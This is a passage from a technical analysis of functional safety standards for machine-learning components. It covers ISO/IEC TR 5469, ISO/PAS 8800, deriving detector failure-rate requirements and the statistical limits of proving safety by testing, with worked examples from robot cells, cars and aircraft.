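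**An optimiser that sets the arm's speed** can affect safety even if it runs on its own computer with no connection to the stop logic, because a faster arm takes longer to stop. If the optimiser makes the arm in the light curtain cell 50% faster and the brakes slow it at the same rate, the braking time rises from 0.9 to 1.35 seconds. A walking worker reaches the arm after 1.25 seconds, while it is still moving, even if the software reacts instantly. Level D therefore requires control of the AI's behaviour as well as segregation, which in this cell means a conventional speed limiter that the optimiser can't override. With that limiter in place, the optimiser can be completely opaque and can even learn in operation.

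*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an AI that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread, to help operators understand the situation. The paper assigns the AI to level D because an independent emergency shutdown system with conventional logic performs the safety function. TR 5469, however, puts aids for a human supervisor at "C or D". A wrong prediction could reassure an operator who would otherwise have acted early, and the shutdown system would then have to act more often. By the demand-rate example, this effect puts the AI at level C. Level D is defensible if the shutdown system makes the risk tolerable without any help from the operators. The level matters because at level C a Class II model needs additional requirements, and a Class III model has no known route to acceptance.

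### From data to acceptance criteria

For a Class II component, engineers have to work out the additional requirements themselves. TR 5469 offers the "three-stage realization principle" to help them. It divides an AI system into acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and from people, and processing to generate outputs. For the detector, these stages are collecting images, training with labels that people have chosen, and scoring each new image in the cell. The principle is meant to make engineers consider the data as well as the software, and isn't a life cycle for the project.

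For each stage, engineers choose desirable properties, such as robustness. They break each property into topics, find methods that address the topics, and derive acceptance criteria from the methods, sometimes with numerical thresholds. An overall argument must then show that these criteria agree with a general principle for accepting risk, such as ALARP (risk must be as low as reasonably practicable) or the French GAMAB ("overall at least as good").

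Annex B applies part of this to a driverless platform that carries materials around a warehouse. Cameras feed a neural network that estimates the distance to whatever each pixel shows. Conventional software turns these distances into a three-dimensional view, checks whether anything is too close, and if so sends a protective stop to the motor. Only the network and its depth image need the new treatment, because existing standards cover the rest. TR 5469 classifies them as A1.

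Specifiability, the first property in the example, applies to all three stages. It concerns what the network has to do and which training images represent the warehouse. Domain shift, a difference between the training environment and the actual warehouse, matters in training and in operation, as do verifiability and interpretability. Robustness to disturbed inputs matters for data acquisition and output. The last property is transparency in the text but explainability in the table that assigns properties to stages. This looks like a slip, since TR 5469 elsewhere distinguishes transparency, which makes information about internal processes available, from explainability, which makes the reasons for a result understandable.

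The example gives individual criteria for verifiability at the output stage. Developers have to define a correct output and the range of inputs to evaluate, then measure performance for pixels, images, sequences of images and whole data sets. They trace the results to existing standards for safety sensors. They also look for failures that occur only when several factors coincide, and set a rule in advance for when testing may stop.

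Measuring performance at several scales is useful because a good figure at one scale can hide a failure at another. An image of 640 by 480 pixels has 307,200 pixels, of which a distant worker's leg might take up 600. A network that classifies every pixel correctly except those of the leg still scores 99.8% on pixels, although it has missed the only object that mattered. How long a failure lasts also matters. At ten images a second, missing the leg in one image delays detection by a tenth of a second, but missing it in ten consecutive images lets a platform moving at 1.5 metres per second travel 1.5 metres without detecting it. The example in TR 5469 lists these kinds of measure but sets no limits for them.

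The annex's car example is more specific about training data. Two people independently label every image, and a third relabels a random tenth of them. Disagreements between the labellers can show where the specification is unclear, for example on whether to label a half-hidden person.

TR 5469 assigns the warehouse network to Class II because developers can identify available methods for each of its properties. This test is generous, since the definition of Class II also requires the methods to achieve the necessary risk reduction. Only the results can show whether they do, so an assessor should treat the class as provisional until the results are available.

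### The objection from adaptive flight control

The three stages run in one direction, from data to output, so they are awkward to apply to a machine whose outputs change its next inputs. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) considers such a machine, the NF-15B, a modified F-15 fighter that NASA flew in the early 2000s with an adaptive neural network in its flight control. The network was meant to let the pilot fly normally after the aircraft lost some control surfaces, for example through battle damage, and to improve certain manoeuvres beyond what standard control allowed.

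In Ladkin's diagram, sensors feed a model of the aircraft and its surroundings. The controller takes the current state from the model and commands the actuators, the aircraft moves, and the sensors measure the result. Ladkin compares this with a passage in TR 5469 about an algorithm that draws on a model's knowledge, "e.g. to make a prediction". He calls such a model an oracle because the algorithm queries it. The flight controller does not query its model and has no other inputs. Ladkin accepts that these two differences might only make the controller a special case, but he considers it an irreconcilable difference that the controller produces commands instead of predictions. He also objects that the algorithm in TR 5469 resembles a software library with little knowledge of the application, whereas the adaptive controller contains the neural network itself and can cause harm with a wrong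 command.

The argument about predictions fails because a prediction is only one example of an output in the passage, as Ladkin acknowledges. A command to move the rudder by two degrees is also an output. The published text also differs from the one he quotes, which may come from an earlier draft. Clause 8.1.2 now divides the AI into a model, which is the formula, and its learned parameters, and safety depends on both. The flight controller fits this description, since it can contain both parts and neither has to be a separate oracle.

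However, Ladkin is right that feedback needs separate treatment. Suppose an aircraft is banked x degrees too far, and once a second the controller commands a correction of 0.8x. If the aircraft responds exactly as commanded, the error falls to x − 0.8x = 0.2x, so 10 degrees becomes 2 and then 0.4. At a higher airspeed, the same command might have three times the effect. The error is then x − 3 · 0.8x = −1.4x, and 10 degrees becomes −14, then 19.6, then −27.4. Every command still pushes the aircraft in the right direction, so a test that checked only the direction of single commands would pass them all. The growing swings appear only when the tester lets each output affect the next input. A note in TR 5469 acknowledges that its three-stage diagram leaves out such feedback loops, so engineers who start from the diagram have to add stability to the list of properties themselves.

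Learning in flight is a bigger obstacle. In NASA's earlier experiment, the crew steered an MD-11 airliner by engine thrust alone, and the network kept adapting in the air. If such a network is part of a safety function, it is A1, and the footnote rules out learning in operation. Engineers could put a conventional protective function between the controller and the actuators, which TR 5469 covers. But the controller could then keep learning only at level D, where it must have no effect on the protection. That is hard to arrange if the pilot needs the network to keep a damaged aircraft in the air. Ladkin's conclusion that TR 5469 does not adequately address adaptive control therefore holds, though his argument about predictions does not support it.

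Ladkin's own proposal distinguishes precise domains, where questions have determinate answers in the real world, from vague ones, where they don't. The warehouse network estimates how far away something is, which is a precise question, and a tester can check the answer with a laser. The robot cell's detector classifies whether something is a person, which is a vague question when only an arm reaches through the fence. If engineers can base the stop on distance, they avoid the vague question, but the robot will then also stop for cables and stray castings. Ladkin adds that a vague model can still be accurate, but people have to judge its accuracy from experience, expert opinion and outcomes.

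### From a technical report to requirements

The original proposal for TS 22440, as recorded by BSI, argues that gaps in the general functional safety standards make AI hard for industries to adopt. ISO and IEC first planned a single document. On 6 May 2024, ISO deleted that project and registered three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples of application. A joint working group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing them. *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a mailing-list post from October 2025, calls for developers to show managed requirements, controlled configurations and solid proof that the concept is valid, even where the required risk reduction is below SIL 1.

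Part 3 is the furthest along on record, but ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* and the parallel IEC record list no step after the committee-draft vote, which closed in April 2026. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, which covers the requirements, and the corresponding entry for Part 2, which covers the guidance, show only the registration in May 2024, although these entries may be out of date. The hydrogen paper, from October 2026, still describes TS 22440 as a committee draft under development.

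India adopted TR 5469 unchanged as a national standard in June 2024, and DIN lists a German edition from July 2025. The report still contains no requirements, but Ladkin points out that courts and other outside organisations treat even informative IEC documents as guidance on what the profession considers good practice. A company that puts its planner at level D may therefore have to defend that choice against a table that TR 5469 offers only as an example.

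## Safety requirements that a learned component can be tested against

The SIL 3 requirement for the robot cell follows from an invented limit of one serious injury in ten million hours. A real developer has to justify such a limit and then convert it into a requirement that testers can check on the model, such as the maximum share of images in which it may fail to detect a person.

### How much risk is acceptable

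For cars, ISO 21448 lets developers base the limit on a general principle of risk acceptance. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists four such principles. Under one of them, ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable), engineers keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost far more than it is worth. Another, GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. A third, positive risk balance, means that people suffer less harm on average with the system than without it.

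Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) starts from the death rate of schoolchildren, the age group least likely to die. Railway engineers conventionally put this rate at 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year and let a single technical system add up to a twentieth of it, or 10⁻⁵ per person a year.

A product can meet some of these principles and fail others. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in some region, and automated cars would kill 60. The risk balance is positive, and the new cars are better overall than what they replace. But if there are 100,000 of these cars and a 20-euro sensor in each would prevent ten of the 60 deaths a year, the sensors would cost 200,000 euros per life saved, counting only the first year, and ALARP would very probably require them. Suppose also that two of the 60 people killed are road workers, because the detector is less reliable at detecting people in reflective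 clothing. If the region has 20,000 road workers, each faces a 10⁻⁴ risk of being killed by these cars in a year, ten times the MEM limit.

MEM can also be more lenient than GAMAB. If a cheaper signalling system raises a rail passenger's yearly risk from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, MEM allows the change but GAMAB doesn't.

Abbaspour and colleagues write that the principles keep the remaining risk no greater than that of a competent driver or the existing system. This holds for GAMAB and the positive risk balance, but ALARP and MEM involve no such comparison. A developer who relies on average risk should at least check the most exposed group separately, since the average can improve while road workers become less safe.

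A positive risk balance also depends on which driver the developer compares the car with. A mandatory Chinese standard planned for July 2027 requires self-driving cars to perform at least as well as a competent and attentive driver, according to *中国拟修法 设自驾车道路交通安全制度* in the Singapore newspaper 联合早报. The UN forum for vehicle regulations took up the question in June 2026, and 人民网's *水平不能低于“老司机”？* (2026) reported the outcome under a headline about the "old driver", Chinese slang for an experienced one. But accident statistics describe the average driver. If drunk, tired and distracted people cause 40% of serious injuries in 5% of driving hours, everyone else's injury rate is about 37% below the average, so a car that is only slightly safer than average would be less safe than an attentive driver.

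### From an injury rate to a failure probability

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour. "L3" means level 3 on the carmakers' scale of automation, at which drivers may look away from the road but must take over on request.

The method requires k·λ_system < λ_human, where λ is the number of injuries per hour of driving and k is a safety factor greater than 1. The condition has to hold separately for all injuries, for severe and fatal injuries, and for deaths. In the paper's example, which uses made-up statistics, human drivers cause 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe or fatal injuries per hour. With k = 2, the system must cause fewer than 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

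Engineers then divide this budget among hazardous situations. For brief events, the formula is

λ_injury = λ_s · p_b · p_c · p_i

where λ_s is how often the situation occurs, p_b the probability that the car behaves wrongly in it, p_c the probability that this leads to a collision, and p_i the probability that the collision injures someone. Suppose a tenth of the budget, 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, goes to pedestrians who step into the lane. This happens once in 1,000 hours, a car that doesn't brake always hits the pedestrian, and half of the collisions are severe or fatal. Then p_b may be at most 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ / (10⁻³ × 1 × 0.5) = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, or one pedestrian in about 67,000. For situations that last, such as following a lorry, engineers use the share of driving time instead of λ_s, and the limit becomes a number of failures per hour.

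Developers can make the situation rarer by narrowing the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is meant to work. But Werling and colleagues point out that this can also make the safety target stricter. If human drivers have fewer accidents in the remaining conditions, the system has to beat a better record.

The limit of one in 67,000 applies to the whole car, so a single detector may fail more often if other sensors back it up. Werling and colleagues consider a car that brakes when at least two of its three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians, respectively. Allowing for the limited data, their estimated failure probabilities are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two sensors fail together is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is within the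 limit. This result depends heavily on independence. If fog blinds two sensors at once in one encounter in 10,000, the car fails about seven times as often as the limit allows.

Aviation guidelines avoid failure probabilities for software, but *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, defines one for a detector. The detector's misses are systematic, because the model's answer to each input is fixed, but the inputs occur with certain frequencies. The failure probability is the sum of the frequencies of all inputs that the model gets wrong.

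This definition is sound, and it makes the failure probability depend on how often each condition occurs. Suppose the detector in the robot cell always misses workers who kneel at dusk and nobody else. If one in 1,000 entries to the cell involves such a worker, the detector's failure probability is one in 1,000. If the factory adds an evening shift and the share rises to one in 200, the failure probability also rises to one in 200, although the detector's weights have not changed. A numerical requirement therefore has to state how often each condition occurs as well as which conditions are allowed.

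### The PAS 8800 lifecycle

ISO/PAS 8800, the specification on AI in road vehicles, begins with the safety requirements that the car's engineers have already assigned to the AI system. Developers refine these requirements until they can be applied to a model, choose a type of model and justify the choice, collect and check data, train the model, and test it alone and then in the car. After release, they monitor for new errors. ISO says in the introduction that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for detailed requirements on the process or the product, so each project also has to build its own assurance argument.

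The work often goes back to an earlier step. If the model misses a requirement, or meets it only under some conditions, its developers must report this to the engineers responsible for the car. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) mentions several responses, such as restricting the operating conditions or adding a different type of sensor. According to the paper, PAS 8800 covers the AI system as a whole and the trained model inside it, while a conventional program that prepares the model's input stays under ISO 26262.

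One example is a network that estimates how full an electric car's battery is. An estimate that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because the charger may overcharge the battery, which can then overheat. A requirement that limits only the average size of the error would be inadequate, because a network that always reads too high and one that always reads too low can both be off by an average of two percentage points, but only the second makes overcharging more likely.

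Developers also have to define what the model will receive. PAS 8800 divides this into a semantic input space, which covers the situations in the world, and a syntactic input space, which covers the form of the data. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for BSI, describes the semantic space with an ODD specification and the syntactic space with characteristics such as image size and resolution.

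An input can be acceptable in one space but not in the other. If low sun shines into the lens, a stop sign on an ordinary street may reach the network as a white blur. A pre-processing program can reject such an image, or one that is too dark or has dead pixels, and the car can then go to a safe state. The same checks will accept a sharp picture of a snow-covered road because it has the right format, even if the ODD excludes snow.

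The requirements must also cover AI safety properties. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm apply three of these to a learned component that decides whether a car is on a road where drivers may take their hands off the wheel. For robustness, the component's accuracy must not fall by 1% or more when satellite positioning is off by five metres, the camera image is noisy or the weather is moderately bad. For fairness, accuracy may differ by at most 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas and between dry and wet roads. For reliability, at least 99% of classifications must be correct, with no more than one false classification in ten hours.

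The reliability figures are inconsistent. Another requirement is that the component produce at least five results a second, or 180,000 in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% allows 1,800 of these to be wrong, but the other limit allows only one in that time. The reliability requirement would make sense if "false classification" meant a whole episode in which the car misjudges the road, but it would then need to define how many wrong results in a row make an episode.

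In the same example, the ISO 26262 analysis rated the unintended hands-off mode below ASIL A because the driver is still responsible for the car. Under ISO 21448, the same hazard needed further assessment. Developers who relied on ISO 26262 alone would have had no safety requirement to refine for the AI.

### The stop-sign case

Hawkins follows a camera-based detector for a British car from its requirements to its tests. The network draws a box around each road sign and names its type. The results go into a database of nearby objects with data from other sensors, and the decision software uses it to control the car. An analysis under ISO 26262 limits how many stop signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles. Hawkins derives three requirements from this limit and the car's braking distance.

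- The detector must find stop signs on the planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- It must place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The 95% applies to frames, whereas the limit on misses per 1,000 miles applies to signs. Suppose the car approaches a sign at 30 miles per hour (13.4 metres per second) and the camera takes 10 frames a second. The car covers 80 metres in about six seconds, so the sign appears in about 60 frames. If the detector missed 5% of frames independently, the chance of missing the sign in all 60 would be 0.05⁶⁰, or about 10⁻⁷⁸.

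But successive frames show nearly the same scene, and a network with frozen weights tends to give similar outputs for similar scenes. The detector may miss a sign behind a branch throughout the approach. A detector that misses 5% of signs entirely and finds the rest in every frame also scores 95%.

The timing of the misses matters too. Braking gently from 30 miles per hour, at 3 metres per second squared, takes 30 metres. If the car needs another second, or 13 metres, to confirm the sign and apply the brakes, it has to detect the sign at least 43 metres away, which means within the first 28 frames. With 100 signs and 6,000 frames, a score of 95% means 300 missed frames, and the table shows how these can affect the car.

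| Missed frames | Frames detected | Signs missed or found too late |
|---|---|---|
| Three scattered frames for each sign | 95% | 0 of 100 |
| All 60 frames of five signs | 95% | 5 of 100 |
| The first 28 frames of ten signs, and 20 scattered frames | 95% | 10 of 100 |

If the car may miss one sign in 1,000 miles and passes 200 signs over that distance, it may miss 0.5% of them. A detector that meets the 95% requirement could therefore be adequate, or it could miss 20 times too many signs. A better requirement would count approaches. For example, it could require that in at least 199 of 200 approaches, the detector finds the sign in at least five of ten consecutive frames before the car is 43 metres away. Testers would then treat each approach as one test, so they would have far fewer tests than images.

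The requirement on false detections is ambiguous. Hawkins probably means that when there is no stop sign, the detector must report none in more than 99% of frames. Read literally, the sentence could also mean that the detector must not report a nonexistent sign with more than 99% confidence. Under that reading, a detector that reported a nonexistent sign in every frame with 98% confidence would comply.

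Even the stricter version doesn't determine how often the car will brake needlessly. At 10 frames a second, a limit of 1% allows up to 360 false detections an hour. If the car brakes only after five detections in a row, and the errors are independent, it brakes needlessly 36,000 × 0.01⁵ = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, or once in about 32 years of continuous driving. But an advertisement with a red octagon may fool the detector in every frame, in which case requiring five detections in a row doesn't prevent needless braking.

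### From three requirements to one metric

Developers need a measure they can apply to images, so Hawkins combines the three requirements into a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector reports. Lowering the detector's threshold usually increases recall and reduces precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is the mean of this area over, for instance, several types of sign.

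Hawkins requires developers to justify that the chosen value satisfies the original requirements. This would be difficult for 0.90, because a detector can pass and still violate the 95% requirement. For example, a detector that never reports a false sign but finds real ones in at most 92% of frames, however low its threshold, has an average precision of 0.92.

Position is a harder problem, because the metric compares boxes in an image, while the requirement is in metres. A detection counts as correct if the predicted box overlaps the true one enough. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose a sign 80 metres away fills a box of 40 by 40 pixels, and the detector draws a box of 29 by 29 pixels in the middle of it. The intersection over union is 29²/40² = 0.53, which passes the common threshold of 0.5. But if the car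 calculates distance from the size of the box, it will place the sign 110 metres away, which is 30 metres too far.

Hawkins asks developers to show that whenever the overlap is too small to pass the image test, the position error exceeds the limit of 1.2 metres. The safety argument needs the converse, that whenever the position error exceeds 1.2 metres, the overlap is too small to pass. Otherwise a detector can pass the image test and still misplace the sign by more than the limit, as in the calculation above. Testing position separately, in metres, would be safer.

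The mAP of 0.90 also has to hold across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. These conditions determine what data the developers need.

| Requirement on the data | How the example meets it |
|---|---|
| Images represent those from the car's camera | A different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution |
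| Only signs found on British roads | Images from Germany, with irrelevant signs removed |
| Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Trained labellers and random checks |
| Equal numbers of images for each sign | Rare wildlife warnings merged into one class, surplus speed-limit signs left out |
| Every viable combination of conditions | Synthetic fog, rain and glare added to existing images |

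The list gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. With 43 types of sign, that makes 74,304 cases, but the data set has only about 52,000 images. Even if some combinations are impossible, real photographs can't cover every case, so the developers have to rely on synthetic images. They check random samples of the AI-generated ones. These checks can remove obviously wrong images but don't show that the network reacts to artificial rain as it would to real rain.

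German data may also differ from British data in ways that the check for irrelevant signs will not find. Germans drive on the right, so most signs stand on the right of the image, while in Britain most stand on the left. Mirroring the images would correct this but reverse the word "STOP". The developers could decide that the data violates the requirement that images be representative of those from the car, but only if someone thinks of this difference.

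For verification, people who did not develop the model assemble a separate data set with more extreme conditions. Fog is especially hard for this detector, and Hawkins wants the detector to perform at least as well in fog as a competent human driver. The selected model keeps an mAP of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5 on an artificial scale. If the ODD includes thicker fog, the developers can improve the model or its data, or ask for a narrower ODD. The car also has to detect when fog reaches this limit, so somebody has to convert a haze level of 0.5 into visibility in metres.

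### The step that PAS 8800 leaves to others

Werling and colleagues object that PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken the car's risk limit down into error rates for the AI component. PAS 8800 refers developers to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for this breakdown. According to the paper, engineers are expected under ISO 26262 to remove every known error, which is impossible for a perception system, while ISO 21448 calls for the breakdown but is vague about how to do it.

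The objection is correct. ISO places hazard and risk analysis outside the scope of PAS 8800, and in the stop-sign case Hawkins converts a rate of misses per 1,000 miles into a figure of 95% of frames without showing a calculation. A document about AI doesn't have to repeat the analysis of the whole car, but the result has to come from another document.

The gap matters less when a driver is watching the road. In Werling and colleagues' example of a lane-keeping assistant, a simple limiter prevents steering too violent for the driver to correct, and the driver corrects gentle drifting. The developers might then accept one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours, a rate that road tests can demonstrate. Above level 2, the driver is no longer an immediate fallback, so the sensors and software must achieve much lower failure rates.

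BMW addresses this by simulating the whole chain. For each hazardous situation, engineers measure how sensor errors depend on factors such as weather and the movement of other vehicles. They then simulate many random combinations of these factors and errors to estimate how often the combinations lead to injury. If the total injury rate is too high, a sensitivity analysis shows whether to improve a component or collect more data about it. Engineers can therefore derive a detector's allowable error rate from the risk limit.

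However, the result only covers situations and dependencies that the engineers included. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that no known method is guaranteed to find every hazardous situation. They also warn that they made their numerical examples less realistic to keep them clear, so outsiders can use the paper to judge the method but not the safety of the actual car.

Pai addresses the same problem for aircraft, using the example of a system that warns pilots who are about to taxi past a "no entry" sign. The system's safety assessment allows the learned component to miss signs with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign because an aircraft encounters two such signs on an average flight. The network examines 12 images of each sign, and a simple program confirms the sign if the network detects it in enough of them.

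The permissible miss rate per image depends on how many detections the program requires. If it requires six, the network may miss the sign in about 12% of images and still meet the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. If it requires ten, which gives better protection against false warnings, the network may miss the sign in only about 1% of images to meet the same limit. These figures assume that errors in the 12 images are independent, but images of one sign from a slowly moving aircraft will be very similar, so the true limits are probably stricter.

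Abbaspour and colleagues propose measuring the component's errors in tests, estimating the resulting risk and comparing it with a target such as one undesired event in a million kilometres. If the risk is too high, developers tighten the requirements and test again. In their hands-off example, a car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour covers 1,000 kilometres in ten hours, so one false classification in that time amounts to 10⁻³ per kilometre. This rate meets the target only if at most one false classification in 1,000 leads to an undesired event. Developers would also need evidence for that fraction, which depends more on drivers than on the network.

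### A target of one incident per 10,000 hours

ISO also considered a second part of PAS 8800 with general requirements. ISO's record for *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* has listed the proposal as abandoned (stage 00.98) since March 2026, though the work may continue under another title.

In September 2026 China announced a new international standard on AI safety in cars, as the broadcaster CRI reported in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026). A Chinese and an American expert co-lead the project, with specialists from Germany, France, Japan and other countries. The standard is supposed to turn general principles into measurable limits for automated driving and set requirements for AI architecture, data sets and hardware.

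Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's automotive standards institute, calls the failure rate one of the most important measures for automated driving and puts the limit at one incident per 10,000 operating hours. Developers would divide this limit among the AI subsystems in different situations, so the project would cover the step that Werling and colleagues find missing.

Li's limit looks weak beside the safety integrity levels. Even the lowest level, SIL 1, requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, a tenth of the rate Li's limit allows.

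But the two can't be compared directly. A SIL applies to a single safety function, and its figures count dangerous hardware failures. Li's figure seems to apply to automated driving as a whole, and he doesn't define "incident". If every incident were a severe injury, the cars would be about 670 times as dangerous as the human drivers in the example by Werling and colleagues. If one incident in 10,000 caused a severe injury and the rest were needless stops or brief errors, the cars would be about a fifteenth as dangerous as those drivers.

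A definition would also help divide the limit among subsystems. Suppose an incident occurs whenever any one of ten subsystems fails, and the limit is shared equally, so that each subsystem may cause one incident in 100,000 hours. A camera that takes 10 frames a second produces 3.6 billion frames in that time, so its developers would still need a rule for how many wrong frames, and which ones, make an incident.

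## What testing and formal proof can show

Once a requirement sets a maximum failure rate for a detector, the detector's developers have to show that it fails less often than that. They can run it on many cases of people entering the robot cell and count the misses. They can also try to prove that it never misses anyone in a defined set of images.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose the detector has probability p of missing each person who enters, and the entries are independent. The chance that it misses no one in n entries is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np reaches ln 20, or about 3. Engineers therefore claim with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n if the detector misses no one in n trials.

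To support a claim of fewer than one miss in 1,000 entries, the cell needs 3,000 entries without a miss, which takes about two months at 48 entries a day. If the detector misses one person during the test, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74, and the same claim needs 4,740 entries.

Testing of a function that runs continuously is measured in hours instead of trials. Showing that the cell meets its limit of one dangerous failure in 10 million hours requires 30 million hours of testing without a failure, or about 3,400 years on one machine. The table gives the test time for the upper limit of each safety integrity level.

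| Level | Failure-free hours | One machine | 100 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| SIL 2 | 3 million | 340 years | 3.4 years |
| SIL 3 | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| SIL 4 | 300 million | 34,000 years | 340 years |

IEC 61508 allows statistical evidence from operation, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) points out. But for a company with 100 machines, this evidence could be enough on its own only for SIL 1 and perhaps SIL 2.

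The 95% means that a detector with a failure probability above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, not that a detector that passed is 95% likely to be good. Suppose suppliers submit 100 detectors for the test with 3,000 entries. Ten are perfect, and 90 miss one person in 1,000. The ten perfect ones pass, and so do about 4.5 of the others, so 31% of the detectors that pass don't meet the requirement.

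### Targets that testing cannot reach

Two papers from 1993 made this problem well known. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take to demonstrate failure rates such as 10⁻⁹ per hour and concluded that such tests were infeasible. They also rejected the alternative of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure probabilities, because the multiplication is valid only if the programs fail independently, and experiments cannot establish independence at these rates either.

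The three-sensor example by Werling and colleagues has the same weakness, because its failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ assumes that the sensors fail independently. Under this assumption, developers need data from only 1,000 encounters, while testing the combined system as a closed box would take roughly 100,000 successful stops. They would need about 270,000 encounters to show by testing alone, at 95% confidence, that the probability of two sensors failing together is below 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Otherwise, they need good physical reasons why nothing blinds a camera and a radar at once.

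Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different calculation in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. An observer who starts with no strong opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failure should give it about even odds of running another t hours without failure. A year without failure is therefore good evidence for about one more such year, but poor evidence for 10,000.

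Kalra and Paddock applied the rule to cars in the RAND Corporation's *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, an automated car would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to 435 million miles.

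### Using what engineers know before the test

These calculations assume that nobody knew anything about the car before the test. Developers normally know a good deal, for instance that a simple emergency-braking program has passed a full review. In Bayesian inference, the assessor expresses this prior knowledge as a probability distribution over possible failure rates, then uses Bayes' theorem to update it with the test results.

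Few assessors can justify a complete probability distribution for the failure rate. An engineer may have grounds to be 90% confident that the rate is below some value, but a smooth curve over all possible rates adds assumptions that nobody has evidence for. When a test has few or no failures, those assumptions can largely determine the result.

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) avoids them. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal ε, and a lower bound on the failure rate any such machine could achieve. Many distributions fit these two statements, and CBI uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

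If the test is free of failures, this distribution has only two points. It puts the probability θ exactly at ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal, and the remaining 1 − θ just above the required limit p. After n miles without a failure, the odds that the car meets the limit are

θ/(1 − θ) · e^(n(p − ε))

A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. Suppose p is the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, and the developers designed the car to be 100 times safer.

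| Confidence in the design before the test | Failure-free miles needed for 95% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

Good prior evidence can therefore reduce the mileage to a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. But the last row shows that a sufficiently confident assessor needs no test, so the result is only as reliable as the argument for θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that later turned out to be free of safety faults. They expect this confidence to come mainly from conventional safety subsystems, such as a program that stops the car, because developers cannot yet prove that a learned component is correctly designed. A developer who has only the learned component will find it hard to justify a θ of 90%.

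A single death considerably increases the mileage needed. The least favourable distribution now puts the good cars at the lower bound, for which Zhao and colleagues give 10⁻¹⁵ per mile as an example. Such a car would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that the car is one of the bad ones. With a prior confidence of 90%, the developers would need about 1.56 billion miles with one death, more than three times what the simple rule requires. Conservative inference can therefore require fewer miles than the simple rule before a failure, but many more after one.

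It also doesn't make the required testing of the robot cell practical. Even with 90% confidence in a goal of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the cell still needs to run for 7.5 million hours, or about 860 years, without a failure.

### How the assumptions fail for a learned detector

The 3/n rule assumes that the inputs are representative, the trials are independent, the software does not change and each result is judged correctly. These assumptions also matter for conventional software, but they fail more easily for a learned component.

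A light curtain stops the robot whatever the worker is wearing, but clothing may greatly affect a camera detector. Suppose the detector always misses people in reflective jackets, and they account for one in 10,000 entries at the time of the test. A test of 3,000 entries has a 74% chance of including none of them, so the detector will probably pass. If their share later rises to one in 100, the miss rate will be ten times the limit that the test seemed to support.

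*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) deals with this problem for cars that move to a new area. According to the paper, assessors often either reuse all of the earlier evidence or discard it. It proposes weighting the evidence instead. With a weight of 0.2, for example, 10 million miles in the old city would count as 2 million in the new one. This is sensible if the cities are similar, but the assessor has to justify the weight, and the old mileage can't show how the detector will react to something the old city didn't have.

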